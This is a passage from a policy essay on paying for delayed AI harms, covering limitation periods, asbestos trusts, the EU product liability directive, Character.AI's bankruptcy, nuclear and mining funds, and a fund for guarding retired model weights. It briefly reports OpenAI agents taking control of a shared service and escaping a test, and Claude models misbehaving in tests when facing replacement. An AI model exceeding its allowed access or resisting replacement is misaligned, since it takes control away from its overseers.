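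The nuclear figures suggest that an insurer's power would come from threatening to cancel cover rather than from raising premiums. The average premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million a year, so a 50 per cent increase would cost the owner about $550,000, which is trivial for a power station. Losing the insurance would be far more serious, because the law requires owners to have it. If AI developers were also required to have insurance, their insurers would have the same power over them. An insurer that learned on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken control of a shared service could have threatened to cancel the company's cover unless the tests stayed off. Without a legal duty to be insured, OpenAI could have let the policy lapse and resumed the tests.

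## Harm that appears years later: time limits, proof and companies that no longer exist

An insurer or a compensation pool pays only if someone can still bring a valid claim. A late claim can fail because the deadline for suing has passed, the evidence is gone or the company no longer exists.

### Three clocks

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. In California, people have two years to sue over most injuries. Such deadlines protect defendants from claims they can no longer answer because witnesses have died and files are gone.

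If the time limit for suing ran from the date of exposure, many claims would expire before the victims knew they were ill. Courts therefore often apply a discovery rule, under which the limit runs from when the victim knew, or reasonably should have known, about the injury and its likely cause. In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), the railway argued that a fireman who had breathed silica dust for about 30 years must have fallen ill too long before he sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the time limit had started to run only when the disease showed itself.

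A statute of repose sets a final deadline that runs from the defendant's act, such as selling a product, regardless of what the victim knew, so a claim can expire before anyone is hurt. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), landowners in North Carolina had learned in 2009 that their well water contained solvents from an old electronics plant. The plant's owner had sold the site in 1987, and state law barred claims brought more than ten years after a defendant's last act. A federal law gave pollution victims a discovery rule, but the Supreme Court held that the law did not displace the state's ten-year deadline.

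Suppose that training in 2026 leaves a coding model prone to omitting a particular safety check. The developer releases the model in February 2027, and a manufacturer uses it that year to write software for an infusion pump. A hospital buys one of the pumps in 2034. In March 2040 a rare sequence of key presses makes the pump deliver too much of a drug, which damages a patient's nerves. Her doctors blame a side effect until June 2043, when an engineer finds the missing check and traces the code to the model. The patient sues the developer that autumn.

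| Rule | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year limitation period | Injury, March 2040 | March 2042 | Too late |
| Two-year period with a discovery rule | Discovery, June 2043 | June 2045 | In time |
| Ten-year statute of repose | Release, February 2027 | February 2037 | Barred three years before the injury |

The discovery rule would help her less if she had suspected the hospital from the start. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that the time limit starts to run once a victim suspects that someone has wronged her, even if she does not know who.

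States differ on final cut-offs for product claims. California has no general cut-off, and Texas sets one at 15 years. A cut-off that covers only products might not apply if a court decided that the model was a service.

The time limit for makers of small aircraft is more flexible. Since 1994, federal law has barred most claims over an aircraft more than 18 years old, but each new part has its own 18-year period. A manufacturer loses this protection if it knowingly concealed relevant safety information from the aviation regulator. Legislators could similarly start a new period when an AI model is retrained and remove protection from a developer that hid a known flaw. Restarting the period would not help the patient, because retraining a model does not change the code it has already written.

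### What happened to asbestos claimants

Asbestos is the main precedent for late claims on a large scale. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, typically appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes in the fibres, so Second World War shipyard workers were still falling ill in the 1980s. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll et al., 2005) estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims in the United States by the end of 2002. Companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Claimants kept about 42 per cent of that, and the rest went on lawyers and other legal costs on both sides.

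Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It could still pay its ordinary bills, but it expected asbestos claims to exceed its assets. Its reorganisation plan moved those claims to a trust, which received cash, shares and part of the company's future profits. The trust opened in 1988, paid its first claimants in full and ran short of cash within about two years. From 1995 it paid 10 per cent of each claim's value, and in 2001 it cut that to 5 per cent.

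Congress adopted the model in 1994 as section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. A court may order everyone with an asbestos claim, including people who are not yet ill, to seek payment from a trust instead of the company. At least 75 per cent of the current claimants who vote must approve. The court must appoint a representative for future claimants, and the trust must be able to treat them much like current ones.

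In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the trusts that bankrupt companies had set up to pay asbestos claims. By then, about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos liabilities, and 60 trusts had paid 3.3 million claims, worth about $17.5 billion. The median trust paid 25 per cent of the value it assigned to a claim, and one paid only 1.1 per cent. Many people claimed from several trusts and also sued solvent companies, so they received more in total than these percentages suggest.

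Even this partial compensation depended on facts that AI victims may lack. Asbestos causes most cases of mesothelioma, so a diagnosis is strong evidence of the cause. An overdose from a faulty pump does not reveal its cause in the same way. The trusts could also estimate future claims from the number of people who had worked with asbestos, though Manville's first estimates were far too low. Nobody could count the people at risk from code that a model wrote for thousands of customers. Section 524(g) covers only asbestos, so Congress would have to extend it before a judge could apply it to an AI developer.

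A large developer does resemble Manville in one useful respect: it may have a valuable business whose future profits could pay claimants for decades.

### Why insurers changed what triggers a policy

Most companies of Manville's generation had bought occurrence policies, which cover harm that happens during the policy year, even if the claim is made much later. An insurer that collected a premium in 1955 could therefore receive a claim in 1985, under legal rules it had not foreseen and at 1985 medical prices. In *Keene Corp. v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court held that every insurer whose policy was in force at any time between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of the disease could be liable. American asbestos and pollution claims were a major cause of the roughly £8 billion that the Lloyd's insurance market in London lost between 1988 and 1992.

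Insurers responded by selling more claims-made policies, which cover claims made during the policy year. When insurers learn of a hazard, they can exclude it or raise the price at the next renewal. These policies usually also exclude harm or conduct before a specified retroactive date. Claims-made cover is now standard for professional mistakes and cyber losses, while coverage under most general liability policies still depends on when the harm occurs.

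An occurrence policy would cover the patient's claim only if it was in force when the pump injured her in 2040, and a claims-made policy only if it was in force when she sued in 2043. Neither would help her if the developer had bought it in 2027. A developer that had closed in 2035 would have neither kind in force on the relevant date, unless it had bought extra cover for late claims. Asbestos victims were better placed, because the fibres had begun to injure them while the old policies were in force.

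The choice matters more for harm that happens early and stays hidden. If the flawed code had let a thief copy medical records in 2027, an occurrence policy from that year could still pay in 2043. A legislature that required developers to buy insurance would therefore have to specify how long the cover must last and how much it must pay.

### The European Union's new product law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) addresses several of these problems and replaces rules from 1985. Each member state must write it into national law. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers. American courts are still deciding whether software is a product.

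The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt. Member states may not cap a manufacturer's liability to victims, so a national version of the Price-Anderson limit would be unlawful for these claims.

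A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the product is still within its control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. This rule suits a hosted model, which the developer can change every day. The outcome is less clear when a developer retires a model that it could still repair, because control depends on the ability to supply updates, but the directive creates no duty to supply them. With published weights, a developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

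Another defence could matter more for flaws hidden in a model's weights. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. A developer might well argue that no known method could have found the coding model's habit in 2027. Member states may restrict this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether while Germany keeps it for most products.

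The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A claimant in an AI case does not have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

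Victims have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. That is more generous than the California rule in *Jolly*. But claims expire ten years after the product first went on the market, or after 25 years if the victim could not sue earlier because a personal injury was slow to appear.

The 25-year period fits asbestos much better than AI. In the pump example, the flaw was hidden for 13 years but the injury in 2040 was immediate, so the claim against the developer would have expired in February 2037. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but that would not help someone hurt by code from the original version. The patient could still sue the pump's manufacturer until 2044, because it sold the pump in 2034. Whether the manufacturer could recover the money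 from the developer would depend on national law and their contract.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A model released before then stays under the 1985 rules unless the developer later modifies it substantially, so both sets of rules will be in use for about ten years (Legal 500, *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

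Many member states were not ready for the new EU Product Liability Directive. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December. Where a state is late, victims generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They can argue that judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive, or seek compensation from the state for its delay.

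Britain's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation in October on treating software and AI as products. It expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### How proof decays

A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence that still exists. By 2043 the developer may have deleted its logs, and the engineers who trained the model may have left. The pump's manufacturer may have used coding models from three developers, and its staff may then have edited the code. Developers and hobbyists also fine-tune models, which means training them further, or merge several into one by combining their weights. If a merged model wrote the code, the flaw might have come from any of the original models or from the merging.

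American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a hormone that doctors once gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer as young adults. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which one had supplied their mothers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took.

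Suppose a court applied this market-share liability to the patient's claim and awarded $10 million. If the developers before the court had 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the market for coding models in 2027, they would pay $5 million, $3 million and $1 million. The patient would not recover the remaining $1 million, because California's Supreme Court later ruled that defendants do not have to cover the shares of absent companies.

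Market-share liability fits DES because every company sold essentially the same drug with the same danger. Many courts refused to extend it to asbestos because asbestos products were not equally dangerous. Coding models also differ, so a developer that had trained its model to include safety checks would pay for a rival's omission, and the amount would depend on its sales, however careful it had been. Market-share liability would be fairer if all the models had inherited the flaw from a common source, such as the same training data. Even then, the court would have to decide whether to measure the market by revenue, users or lines of code, and would need records of those figures.

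Record-keeping duties would help more. Companies could label each piece of agent-written code with the model and version that produced it, and keep the label for as long as the code is in use. Developers could also keep a copy of each model they release. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. An expert in 2043 could then run the old model and see whether it still left out the safety check. But a stored model could be stolen, so the developer would have to encrypt it and restrict access, as OpenAI did with its prototype.

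Logs are harder to justify keeping, because they take up more space and contain users' private conversations. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documents for ten years, once its rules for those systems apply. Neither period would reach 2043. The product liability directive gives developers some reason to comply, since a product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective, but the directive does not set a period for keeping the logs.

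Germany's new law may help when a developer has disappeared. According to A&O Shearman, courts there can order third parties, including suppliers and service providers, to disclose evidence. A cloud company that had hosted the model might have to hand over any evidence it had kept.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Victims also need a defendant that still has money. Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its case is a recent example of what happens to injury claims when an AI developer breaks up, although it does not test how the law would handle a catastrophe, because Character.AI is a consumer company.

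Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*. By the time it filed for bankruptcy, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, Mint reports. The company had reached preliminary settlements with five of the families that had sued it over harm to their children, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. It hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve the remaining lawsuits and the state government investigations.

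The company had already lost much of its value. Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters. That is nine times the $20 million Disney offered for a permanent licence to the company's technology. Injured users may have a claim on the licence fee, but the $180 million belongs to the employees. State attorneys general complained that the hiring had also made the company less attractive to other bidders.

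Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer gets the assets, and people with claims against the old company have to seek payment from the proceeds. In other asset sales, the buyer can inherit the seller's liabilities if a court finds that the deal was really a merger. The draft order for Disney's purchase ruled this out and left the lawsuits with Character.AI, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026).

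On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, had won the auction for the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, and that Disney had won its licence. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The sales would therefore raise at most $44.7 million in cash, before the costs of the bankruptcy. Both sales still needed a judge's approval at hearings due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete them around the end of the month.

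People who have already sued can at least argue over that money. Someone who recognises an injury years from now may find that the old company has distributed everything. There will be no section 524(g) trust to pay them, and no court-appointed representative will have bargained for a share on their behalf. The EU directive allows member states to compensate victims of insolvent or defunct manufacturers through special schemes, but does not require them to set up such schemes.

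The claimants may still be able to sue others. Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, joined in the earlier settlements. According to Realtid, the judge allowed the sale process to continue but did not approve the protection from lawsuits that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. He may consider that protection later, but his power to grant it is limited because the Supreme Court ruled in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that a reorganisation plan generally cannot release parties other than the bankrupt company from claims without the claimants' consent.

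Another difficulty is what happens to the company's records. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but a child who sues as an adult may need those conversations as evidence. The court could order someone independent to keep them sealed until the deadlines for such claims have passed.

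Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wanted the court to delay the sale of the models too, until the court knew whether the company had built them from data it had no right to use. Safety flaws also raise the question of whether to delay a sale, because a sale can pass a dangerous model to a new owner while the old injury claims stay with the seller. The new owner would still be liable for its own conduct after the purchase.

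A bankruptcy sale does not always block the claims of people harmed by a hidden flaw. In 2009 General Motors sold its business to a new company free of most claims. Five years later the new company recalled millions of cars for faulty ignition switches, which some of the old company's staff had known about for years. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale could not block the claims of owners whom the old company should have warned but did not. A developer that sold its business in 2035 without knowing about the coding model's flaw would be in a stronger position than General Motors, because it could not have warned a patient whom the pump would injure five years later.

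## Money set aside for clean-up and retirement

Character.AI's claimants must share whatever its sale raises, because nobody required the company to set money aside while it was in business. The law is stricter with some industries that leave lasting hazards. Before starting work, the owner of a nuclear power station or a coal mine must prove that money for the clean-up will exist. This proof, called financial assurance, can be a trust fund, bond, guarantee or insurance. Price-Anderson pays for accidents, which may never happen, while financial assurance covers closure, which every reactor and mine eventually faces. AI models are also retired, often within a few years of their release.

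### Nuclear decommissioning trusts

Decommissioning a reactor means taking it out of service and reducing the radioactivity until the site is safe to release. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants*, this generally costs $300 million to $400 million. About 70 per cent of owners are allowed to build up the money over the plant's working life. Most are utilities with regulated prices, so their customers pay through their electricity bills. The other owners must pay in advance or provide a guarantee, for example from a parent company.

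The NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* sets the minimum sum with a formula. For a pressurised water reactor, the most common American type, with a thermal power P of between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts, the minimum is 75 + 0.0088P, in millions of 1986 dollars. The minimum for a 3,000-megawatt reactor is therefore $101.4 million. Each year the owner multiplies the 1986 figure by 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B to account for rising costs, where L, E and B are the costs of labour, energy and waste burial relative to 1986. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial cost ten times as much, the multiplier would be 4.54 and the minimum about $460 million.

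The money is held in a trust or similar account outside the owner's control, which should keep it away from other creditors if the owner goes bankrupt. Owners that are not regulated utilities may not invest it in their own shares or bonds. Before decommissioning starts, the trustee must generally give the NRC 30 working days to object to a withdrawal. After the plant closes, the owner may spend 3 per cent on planning. It can start using the rest 90 days after it submits a plan for the work, unless NRC staff object.

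Owners report on their funds every two years while a plant is running and every year once it is near closure or closed. An owner that reports a shortfall has until the next report to correct it, and can do so by adding money, obtaining a parent company's guarantee or relying on growth in the trust. After closure, the owner must provide more financial assurance if the fund won't cover the remaining work. At Peach Bottom Unit 1, a closed reactor in Pennsylvania, the NRC accepted charges on electricity customers that will rise to cover any gap. An AI developer has no captive customers to charge in this way.

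*Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (Kock, 2026) reports that the trusts for 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, and those for 23 reactors in decommissioning held $11.5 billion. NRC staff found no shortfalls at the operating reactors, but the NRC's minimum funding formula leaves out the cost of removing spent fuel and non-radioactive buildings. *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts*, a study by the investment consultancy Callan, found that site-specific estimates totalled more than $85 billion in 2020, compared with $44 billion under the formula. A fund can therefore meet the NRC's minimum and still be too small to cover all the work the owner has to do.

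### Bonds for coal mines

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires American coal companies to restore the land they mine. To get a permit, a company submits a plan for regrading and replanting the site and protecting its water. The regulator estimates what it would cost to finish the plan itself if the company did not, and the company must provide a bond for that amount. Usually a surety company guarantees the bond for an annual fee, which the financial think tank Carbon Tracker put at about 1 per cent of the bond's value.

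The regulator releases the bond in stages, which gives the company a financial reason to do each part of the work. It can return 60 per cent once the company has refilled and regraded the land and controlled the drainage, and more once new plants are established. The company gets the rest after the plants have survived for five years, or ten in dry areas.

If the company abandons the site, the regulator collects the bond and uses it for the clean-up. The Government Accountability Office counted more than 450 such forfeitures between July 2007 and June 2016. According to its report *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), the money was enough in about 52 per cent of cases and too little in 22 per cent, and regulators did not yet know whether it was enough in the rest.

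Water pollution is one reason mine clean-up bonds fall short. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the original bond includes nothing for treating it. If the pollution appears anyway, often late in the mine's life, the company may be unable to pay more. A fund for retired AI models would have the same weakness if regulators set its size by assuming that nobody would steal a model.

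### Self-bonding and the coal bankruptcies

The Act also lets states accept a self-bond, which is a company's own promise to pay. A company can qualify with an A credit rating, a net worth of $10 million, or $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, among other conditions. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States.

Three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. GAO puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, while Insurance Journal (2016) reported $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. To keep the mines open, states accepted priority claims to much smaller sums in case the companies liquidated. The figures below are from Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Coal Mine Companies Should Cover Full Cleanup* (2016), except Peabody's priority claim, which is from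 Inside Energy (2016).

| Company | Self-bonds | Priority claim for states | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (Wyoming) | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch (Wyoming) | more than $450 million | $75 million | less than 17% |
| Peabody (all states) | $1.47 billion | $200 million | 14% |

Peabody started to renew its Wyoming self-bonds 13 days before it filed for bankruptcy. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General found in its *Investigative Report of Coal Self-Bonding in Wyoming* (2018) that Peabody had not lied. The company had applied through a subsidiary that met the financial test, and had disclosed doubts about whether it could stay in business. Wyoming's regulator had also followed its rules, which required it to judge companies by audited year-end accounts and ignore more recent figures.

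Regulators were also reluctant to act when they did see trouble. In 2015 Wyoming ordered Alpha to replace its self-bond, but it let the company keep mining without a valid bond because income from the mines seemed the best hope of paying for the clean-up. Alpha replaced the bond about 17 months after the order. Peabody arranged $1.26 billion of surety bonds for its exit from bankruptcy, according to World Coal's *Peabody Energy announces plans for US reclamation assurances*. The states avoided the worst outcome only because the companies survived.

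The public did lose money on another promise that coal companies had backed with their own finances. They can insure themselves for the benefits they owe to miners with black lung disease. Alpha and two other self-insured companies had provided $27.4 million in collateral when they went bankrupt, but GAO reports that an estimated $865 million in benefits they owed passed to a federal trust fund.

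A frontier developer could easily pass the coal industry's test for self-bonding, but its promise to pay would be just as unreliable, because a fall in demand could hurt several developers at once, as it did the coal companies. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds. An AI law could exclude self-bonds from the start and require money or a guarantee from outside the company.

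### Superfund: paying when nobody saved

Congress also had to deal with hazards that nobody had set aside money to clean up. In 1980, after buried chemicals had driven families from their homes at Love Canal in New York State, it passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund. Under the law, the government can clean up a site and recover the cost from its current owner, those who owned it when the waste was dumped, the companies that sent the waste, and some of the transporters.

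Liability under the Act is strict and retroactive, so it covers even waste that companies dumped lawfully before 1980. Courts usually make it joint and several, so any one company may have to pay the whole bill and then try to collect from the others. If three companies had polluted a site that cost $90 million to clean and two had closed, the third could owe all $90 million, whereas under the market-share rule from the DES cases it would owe only its own share.

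A company can avoid paying the full clean-up cost by showing a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), a pesticide distributor had gone out of business, and the government sought the cost from two railways that had leased the distributor part of the site. The Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the railways owed only 9 per cent, which left the government to pay most of the cost.

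Superfund has cleaned up many sites, but slowly. By 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency had finished building the necessary works, such as caps and treatment systems, at more than 1,200 of the roughly 1,800 sites it had ever put on its priority list, and had removed about 460 from the list. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) found that clean-ups reduced birth defects by 20 to 25 per cent among babies whose mothers lived nearby.

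Disputes over who should pay for clean-up have been expensive. Acton and Dixon (1992), in RAND's *Superfund and Transaction Costs*, found that legal and other transaction costs made up about 88 per cent of what a group of insurers spent on Superfund claims. Much of this went on arguments with customers over whether old policies covered pollution. For large industrial companies the share was 21 per cent. Business policies today that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risks could lead to similar disputes.

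Congress could pass a similar law after an AI disaster. Retroactive liability would raise money for the clean-up, but it could not make developers more careful about decisions they had already made, and it would collect nothing from developers that had closed. It could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it had left the business. Superfund also required the EPA to make hazardous industries prove that they could pay, which was meant to lead them to save in advance. The EPA proposed its first such rule, for metal and mineral mines, in January 2017 and abandoned it that December.

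### What an AI retirement fund would pay for

A retired model leaves several jobs that somebody has to pay for.

| Job | What the money would buy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding old weights | Encrypted storage, access controls and tests by outside security experts | The job lasts as long as the weights are worth stealing |
| Deleting weights | Destruction of every known copy, with an independent check | No check can rule out an unknown copy |
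| Keeping logs | Secure storage and supervised access | Logs contain users' private conversations |
| Looking for stolen copies | Searches of online services and tests of suspicious models | A thief can run a copy in private |
| Removing agent-written code | Tracing, repairs and help for the people who maintain the software | The code is on other people's machines |
| Warning affected people | Investigation, messages and technical advice | The developer must know whom the model affected |

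Deleting the weights would end the danger from copies the developer still held, but it would also destroy evidence that someone like the infusion pump patient might need. As a compromise, the developer could give an encrypted copy to an independent custodian, with the key held elsewhere, and the custodian could delete it once the deadlines for late claims had passed. The fund could pay the custodian even if the developer had closed.

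Nuclear rules require a reactor's owner to keep records, until the licence ends, of any spill that left significant contamination or may have spread to places that are hard to reach. A comparable AI rule could require developers to record which outside systems their agents have entered and what code they left there. These records would be much smaller than a full archive of conversations, so they would cost less to keep and expose fewer users' secrets. Without them, a developer could not remove the code or warn the people running it.

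Even with a list of the affected software, a developer has no right to change other people's code. It could send a repair to the maintainers of an open-source project and pay for their time, but customers might go on using the old version for years. The fund would therefore pay for an attempt at clean-up, and a regulator would have to decide how much effort was enough before releasing the remaining money.

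### What developers promise about retired models

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of those used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps a record. Anthropic's reasons were that some users and researchers value old models, that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and, most speculatively, that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

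Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its current policy, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again. OpenAI has also kept at least one retired model, the prototype from the July incident, which it encrypted.

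Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights could help injured people, because the weights would be available as evidence, though Anthropic did not make the promise for that purpose. But the promise lasts only as long as the company. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the promise would not oblige anyone to pay for guarding the weights, and creditors might want to sell them. A trust outside the company's control could keep guarding them.

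A developer must guard a model's weights for as long as it keeps them, and each new model adds to the collection. Anthropic calls preservation low-cost, which is true of storage, but protecting the weights from a foreign intelligence service is much more expensive. The company must also protect any backups and vet the staff who have access.

The danger from a stolen model may shrink with time. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little from stealing the old one. The NRC similarly lets the owner of a closed reactor leave it under guard while its radioactivity decays, although the owner must normally finish decommissioning within 60 years. But progress in published models can't be predicted the way radioactive decay can, and a thief might train a stolen model further and make it dangerous again. A regulator would therefore do better to review the risk every few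 years than to set a fixed end date.

### An illustrative fund

The cost of guarding a model can be turned into a single sum with the standard formula for the present value of a series of payments:

F = C × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

F is the fund needed on the day the model retires, C is the yearly cost, n is the number of years and r is the fund's growth rate after inflation. Suppose that guarding one model costs $3 million a year, searching for stolen copies $1.5 million and storing logs $500,000, so C is $5 million. These costs are invented, as is the 30-year custody period used for n. The example sets r at 2 per cent, the real growth rate that the NRC normally lets reactor owners assume.

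The fund would then need about $112 million. It would earn interest while paying out $5 million a year in today's prices, and would run out after the last payment. The amount needed depends heavily on how long the payments last and on the growth rate.

| Years of custody | Fund at 0% growth | Fund at 2% growth | Fund at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $150 million | $112 million | $77 million |
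| 60 | $300 million | $174 million | $95 million |

If the developer also needs $20 million at retirement to warn people and repair agent-written code, the total for 30 years at 2 per cent is $132 million. A developer with $100 billion in assets could easily afford that, but a company as short of cash as Character.AI could not.

The timing of payments into the fund matters more for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor may earn money for 40 years or more before its owner needs the fund. If a developer planned to sell a model for three years, it would have to save about $43 million at the end of each year. If it withdrew the model after one year because of a safety problem, the fund would be $89 million short. A research prototype might never earn anything. A law should therefore require the developer to pay before training or release, or to provide an outside guarantee for any amount not yet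 saved.

The fund would pay for guarding the model's weights, but it would not compensate people harmed after a theft. Suppose there were a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone would steal the weights and cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm would be $10 million a year, on top of the $5 million a year spent on guarding them. Society would be better off if the developer deleted the weights, unless keeping them brought benefits worth more than $15 million a year. A developer that paid only the $5 million might keep them anyway, so it would need liability insurance as well as the fund.

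### Hazards that money cannot remove

Once a model's weights have been published and copied, no fund or bond can pay to reverse the release, and guarding the original achieves nothing. Money could help in other ways, for example by repairing software that the model is good at attacking, but the hazard is permanent and nobody can say when that work would be finished. Coal law tries to prevent permanent water pollution by refusing permits to mines expected to cause it. A legislature could take the same approach to the most dangerous models by deciding in advance whether to allow publication.

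The costs of the other jobs are also largely unknown. The NRC could write its formula because engineers can measure a reactor and list the parts they have to remove. But the formula was meant for large plants and could require small ones to set aside too much money, so the commission proposed in July 2026 to let some new reactors use estimates for their own designs, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. AI has no comparable engineering estimate, and a model's size is a poor guide to how much faulty code its agents have left in other people's systems.

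Most proposals for AI funds concern compensation for disasters. Trout's government fee, Friedman's shared liability and the catastrophe bonds proposed by AI Frontiers would not fund the routine guarding of a retired model. Detailed plans for a retirement fund appear scarce. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make its bonds a condition of a licence, and a legislature could attach a retirement fund to the same licence. The fund could start by covering custody and log storage, for which developers can already get prices, with the amount revised each year as the actual costs became known.

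## Personal responsibility of executives and directors

The company pays for a retirement fund, an insurance policy or an award of damages, but rules on personal responsibility put an executive's or director's own money, career or liberty at stake. These rules can deter where damages do not, because a prison sentence or an industry ban does not depend on what the company can pay.

American law holds company officers liable for wrongs they personally took part in, but not merely for running the company. Florida's suit against OpenAI also names its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". Personal participation is hard to prove in a large organisation, where one person sets up the test machines and someone several levels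 higher sets the deadline. Four bodies of law deal with this difficulty in different ways.

### Officers with the power to prevent a violation

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American courts can convict an executive who did not know about the offence. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought medicines from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. After it shipped some that were adulterated or misbranded, a jury convicted him but not the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The Court reasoned that the food and drug law did not require proof that he knew of any wrongdoing, and that he had a "responsible share" in the shipments.

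*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned an executive much further from the violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. His staff assured him that they were dealing with the problem, but a second inspection also found rodents. Park was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

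A first offence is also punishable by up to a year in prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company that caused a large salmonella outbreak, to three months each. An appeals court upheld the sentences, although the government had found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine from *Park* applies mainly to offences under food, medicine and pollution laws. Congress has not made it an offence of this kind to let an AI agent escape from a test, so prosecutors could not use the doctrine against an AI executive for such an escape unless Congress passed a new law.

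### Signing for the accounts

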